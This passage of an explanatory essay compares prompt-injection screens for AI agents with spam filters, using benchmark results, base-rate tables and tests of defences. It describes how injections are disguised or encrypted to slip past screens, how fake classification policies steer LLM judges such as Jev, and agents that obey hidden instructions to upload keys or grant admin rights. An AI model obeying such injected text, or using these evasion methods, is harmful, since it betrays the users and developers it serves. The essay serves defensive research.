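Still, the drop on unfamiliar text is too large to dismiss. DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources and between 10% and 35% of the others. This is the old problem of fitting weights to past attacks. Akinrele and Gowda trained their detectors on only 694 texts, and a larger collection would probably help, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, a September 2026 test of seven detectors, one trained on about 27,000 texts caught at least 99% of new attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 44% of those phrased in the language of programming.

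### Evidence from outside the text

Email providers have a lot of evidence about a message before they look at its words. Sender authentication lets the receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names. The provider can also track how much spam that domain has sent, detect when thousands of accounts are receiving the same message at once, and learn from people who report spam. SpamAssassin also uses some of this evidence in its test for trusted servers.

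So the success of email filtering is not the success of text classifiers alone. A developer who expects an injection screen to do as well is comparing one component with a whole system. Some of the other components could be rebuilt for web pages and documents, but most would be weaker:

| Signal | For a screen that reads web pages or documents |
| --- | --- |
| Sender authentication | Confirms which site a page came from, but not who wrote a comment on it |
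| Reputation | Useful for sites and software packages, but not for strangers' posts on reputable sites |
| Volume | Available to a provider that screens for many customers, but a targeted injection may appear only once |
| User reports | Rare, because the user may never see the injection |

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, show how little the source of a text can reveal about whether it is safe. They gave AI agents 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a system, and hid an attacker's instructions in material the agents would come across, including file contents, file names, settings, archives and the output of other programs. In one example, the instruction is a comment in a script that the agent has good reason to read, and even a project with an excellent reputation can contain such a comment from a stranger.

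The same experiments suggest why users would report few injections. GPT-5 often carried out the injected instructions as part of the job, and it still completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs. A person who gets the working program they asked for has little reason to complain, whereas people can see the spam that reaches their inbox.

Using volume and reputation as signals also requires a record of earlier requests. The detectors in *PIDS-Bench*, like most screens in this field, judge each text separately and keep no such record. A developer could record which sources have recently triggered the screen and treat their next texts more strictly. This would hinder attackers who make hundreds of attempts from one address, but it wouldn't stop someone who practised on a copy of the screen and sends only the finished attack.

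Unlike an email provider, an agent's developer can check what the user asked for, which passages came from the user and which from a file, and what the agent is about to do. If the task is to correct spelling mistakes, the agent has no reason to send anyone a private key, even if the text that prompted it looks harmless. A screen that reads only the incoming text can't use this evidence.

### Persuading a person and steering a model

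Spam has to make sense to a person. The spammer in Salman and colleagues' work could swap letters and insert symbols, but the recipient still had to be able to read the advertisement and want the product. This limits how far spammers can disguise a message, so filters still have something to detect.

An injection needs to work only on a model, so it doesn't have to look plausible to a person. It can be hidden as white text on a white page, or written in a form that people can't read but a language model can decode. If the protected model can decode a passage and the screen can't, the screen may be judging what looks like noise. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a technique that goes further and keeps malicious instructions encrypted until after they have entered the system.

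Developers can train a screen on disguises they know about. In *PIDS-Bench*, two language models trained on look-alike letters, invisible characters and symbols in place of letters caught about 99% of attacks disguised in those ways. But every kind of disguise in the test was also in the training data, so the test didn't measure how well the models would catch a new kind.

Another option is to treat unreadable text as suspicious, as the rule worth 2.8 points does with long coded strings. Such strings are common in source code and on web pages, so this would raise false alarms in the material that coding agents read. Or the developer can use a screen that decodes text as well as the protected model does, which usually means another large language model. That costs more, and a large language model, unlike a word filter, can follow the instructions in the text it screens.

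The attacker is also limited because an injection must work on a particular model inside a particular piece of software, and the attacker may not know which. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded with one agent program and replayed them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and the same task. Only 22% succeeded again. In the email-assistant contest, texts that escaped detection were less likely to steer the assistant than detected texts.

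People differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. A spammer expects nearly every recipient to ignore the message, but an injection that works reliably on a popular assistant may work against a large share of its users. An attacker therefore has reason to put far more effort into it than into one spam message.

### The cost of one miss

Most people lose a few seconds to a spam message, and spammers depend on volume. If a better filter halves the spam that gets through, it roughly halves both the nuisance and the spammer's income. The average detection rate is therefore a fair measure of how much good the filter does.

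An attacker who wants one company's password file needs only one success. If the attacker makes 100 statistically independent attempts, a screen that catches 98% of attacks has an 87% chance of letting at least one through. Raising the catch rate to 99% halves the average number of misses but lowers that chance only to 63%.

A single successful attack in *INFUSE* can make the agent upload a private login key or other credentials, give an outsider's account administrator rights, or set the computer to run the attacker's script every minute. The last two have longer-lasting effects because the attacker can keep coming back after someone has found and deleted the injected text.

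Prompt injection is more like phishing than spam. In phishing too, a single miss can be serious, because one stolen password can give an attacker access to a whole company, and people who build phishing filters have always had to worry about this. But a phishing victim has to be tricked into typing the password, while an agent may already have access to it.

An injection that gets past the screen may still fail. With no defence, the fixed attacks in *INFUSE* succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. The damage a successful attack can do also depends on what the developer allows the agent to access. An assistant that can summarise mail but can't send any has fewer ways to leak it.

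### Screens that take instructions

A spammer can add words that lower a word filter's score, but can't tell the filter to ignore its rules. An LLM judge reads its own instructions and the suspect text as one sequence, just as the protected model does, so an attacker can try to instruct the judge too.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's researchers found scripts on its platform that contained hidden instructions for its detection systems. The researchers then tested how similar instructions affected the classifications of several language models.

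A model that can't write text might seem safer. Jev, released in September 2026 by TypeSafe AI, returns only structured decisions with probabilities. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), presents this as a way to make fast decisions that other software can use directly, and writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". A developer could ask it whether a text is an injection and get a probability.

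A month later, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026), in *Jev as a judge*, published a test of Jev as an injection detector for the monitoring company Datadog. They found that an attacker could steer its decisions with a fake classification policy, text made to look like the rules Jev was supposed to apply. The same approach got past a check on risky tool use in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Restricting a screen's output doesn't help much against this attack, because the attacker only wants to change the decision.

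Datadog has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI Guard, a competing screen that uses an LLM judge and might be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Two weeks earlier, Karo and ToxSec (2026) had warned in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security* that attackers "have every reason to manipulate its inputs". They recommended using Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious requests, but not to decide what an agent may do. This was an informed opinion that they had not tested. Better support comes from research on other models, including the adaptive attack on language-model evaluators and the attacks on web-page guards that Cao and colleagues used to train WARD.

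Instructions in a single passage could sway several members of a weighted vote at once. The five judges in the Singapore study all followed the same form, so a counterfeit copy of it might sway all of them, whatever their weights. A small classifier that only produces a score would not follow those instructions, and it might even flag the passage as suspicious, since ordinary emails rarely contain rules for classifying emails. This is a reason to include at least one such classifier and to give it enough weight to flag a text alone, provided its false-alarm rate is low enough.

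### When attacks are rare

About two thirds of the emails in the 2007 collection that Biggio and colleagues used were spam. Injections are probably much rarer in the emails, web pages and documents that an assistant reads, so at the same error rates, a larger share of flags would be false alarms.

Take a screen that catches 98.66% of attacks and flags 0.82% of harmless texts, about as good as Salman and colleagues' retrained BERT was on spam with altered spacing. For every 100,000 texts, the results depend on how many are attacks:

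| Share of texts that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 49,330 | 410 | 99% |
| 5% | 4,933 | 779 | 86% |
| 1% | 987 | 812 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 819 | 11% |

If one text in a thousand is an attack, about nine in ten flags will be false alarms, and the person reviewing them may soon stop reading carefully. To make half the flags correct at that attack rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

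*PIDS-Bench* reports the same effect for its best detector, a version of DeBERTa with an F1 of 0.988. If one text in ten is an attack, 89% of the detector's flags are correct. That share drops to 43% if one text in a hundred is an attack, and to 7% if one in a thousand is.

A screen can be worth using even if most of its flags are false alarms. In the last row of the table, the screen stops 99 attacks and raises 819 false alarms, or about 8 for each attack. If the system simply withholds flagged texts, the screen is worthwhile when an attack does more than 8 times as much harm as withholding a harmless text. If only one attack in five would have worked on the model without the screen, a successful attack has to do about 40 times as much harm. An attack that steals a login key easily does that much harm, but one that moves a newsletter to the top of a summary doesn't.

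The serious harm a missed attack can do favours a flag-if-any rule, but the rarity of attacks favours a rule that requires more agreement. Spam filters rarely faced both problems at once, since spam was common and one missed message did little harm. SpamAssassin's developers could therefore let some spam through to keep false alarms very rare.

### False alarms on real text

The false-alarm rate depends on what people write about. *PIDS-Bench* includes 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they concern security, instructions or the workings of AI systems. The best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts and 31% of these. The 31% figure is a stress-test result, not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but a company that uses an assistant for security work might see a lot of such text.

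Part of the reason is visible in a simpler detector that scores individual words. The words it weighted most heavily as signs of an attack included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system", which are also common in harmless discussions of software. It gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless prompt that asked for help in making a legal research tool resist hijacking.

Format also affects false positives. The researchers wrapped some of the harmless security-related prompts in JSON, a format tools often use to return data to an agent. The best detector flagged 72% of the wrapped prompts, compared with 38% of the full set they came from.

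Raising the same detector's threshold could not bring false alarms on the 872 prompts below about 23% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. Adding 419 harmless examples full of security language to the training data cut false alarms from 48% to 0.1% on specially written test prompts similar to those examples, but barely changed them on prompts from public collections, where they went from 31.4% to 31.0%.

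Voting would not obviously help either. The three detectors the researchers trained flagged 46%, 46% and 31% of the 872 prompts. If their false alarms were independent, a majority vote would flag about 37%, more than the 31% flagged by the best detector alone. Majority voting greatly reduces errors that are rare in each detector, but it does little when the detectors are wrong nearly half the time. A unanimous rule would flag about 7% under the same assumption, but an attacker would then need to fool only one of the three.

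### Changing the reader

An email provider can't do much about how people react to spam, but the developer of an assistant can change how the model treats the text it reads. That change may be more effective than a screen.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches with five models, on attacks and tasks that they chose because the attacks often succeeded there:

| Defence | Average attack success |
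| --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Rewriting the text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Marking where each text came from | 25.7% |
| Hardened instructions | 14.3% |

The two guard models read everything the agent came across and replaced any text they flagged with a notice, which cut attack success by about one quarter. With hardened instructions, the developer put the user's original task between special markers, told the agent to follow only that task, and repeated the rule after every step. This cut attack success by about three quarters.

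Hardened instructions lowered Gemma 3 12B's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 17 percentage points and raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 42. The comparison between defences is somewhat rough, because for four of the five models the researchers tested the guards on ten tasks and the other three defences on seven.

The result is weak evidence of how well a good injection screen would perform. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are general safety classifiers trained mainly to recognise harmful conversations, and an instruction to change a settings file doesn't look like one. In *PIDS-Bench*, a smaller version of Llama Guard caught only 42% of injections. WARD, which was trained on attacks against web agents and against guards, might have done much better in the same position.

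More importantly, Nguyen and colleagues used fixed attacks, and the ranking could change against attackers who adapt. In the email-assistant contest, a larger share of teams beat spotlighting, which also marks outside text as data, than beat the LLM judge. Training the model itself to resist injection has the same problem. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 8% against Meta SecAlign, the version trained to resist them. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat SecAlign.
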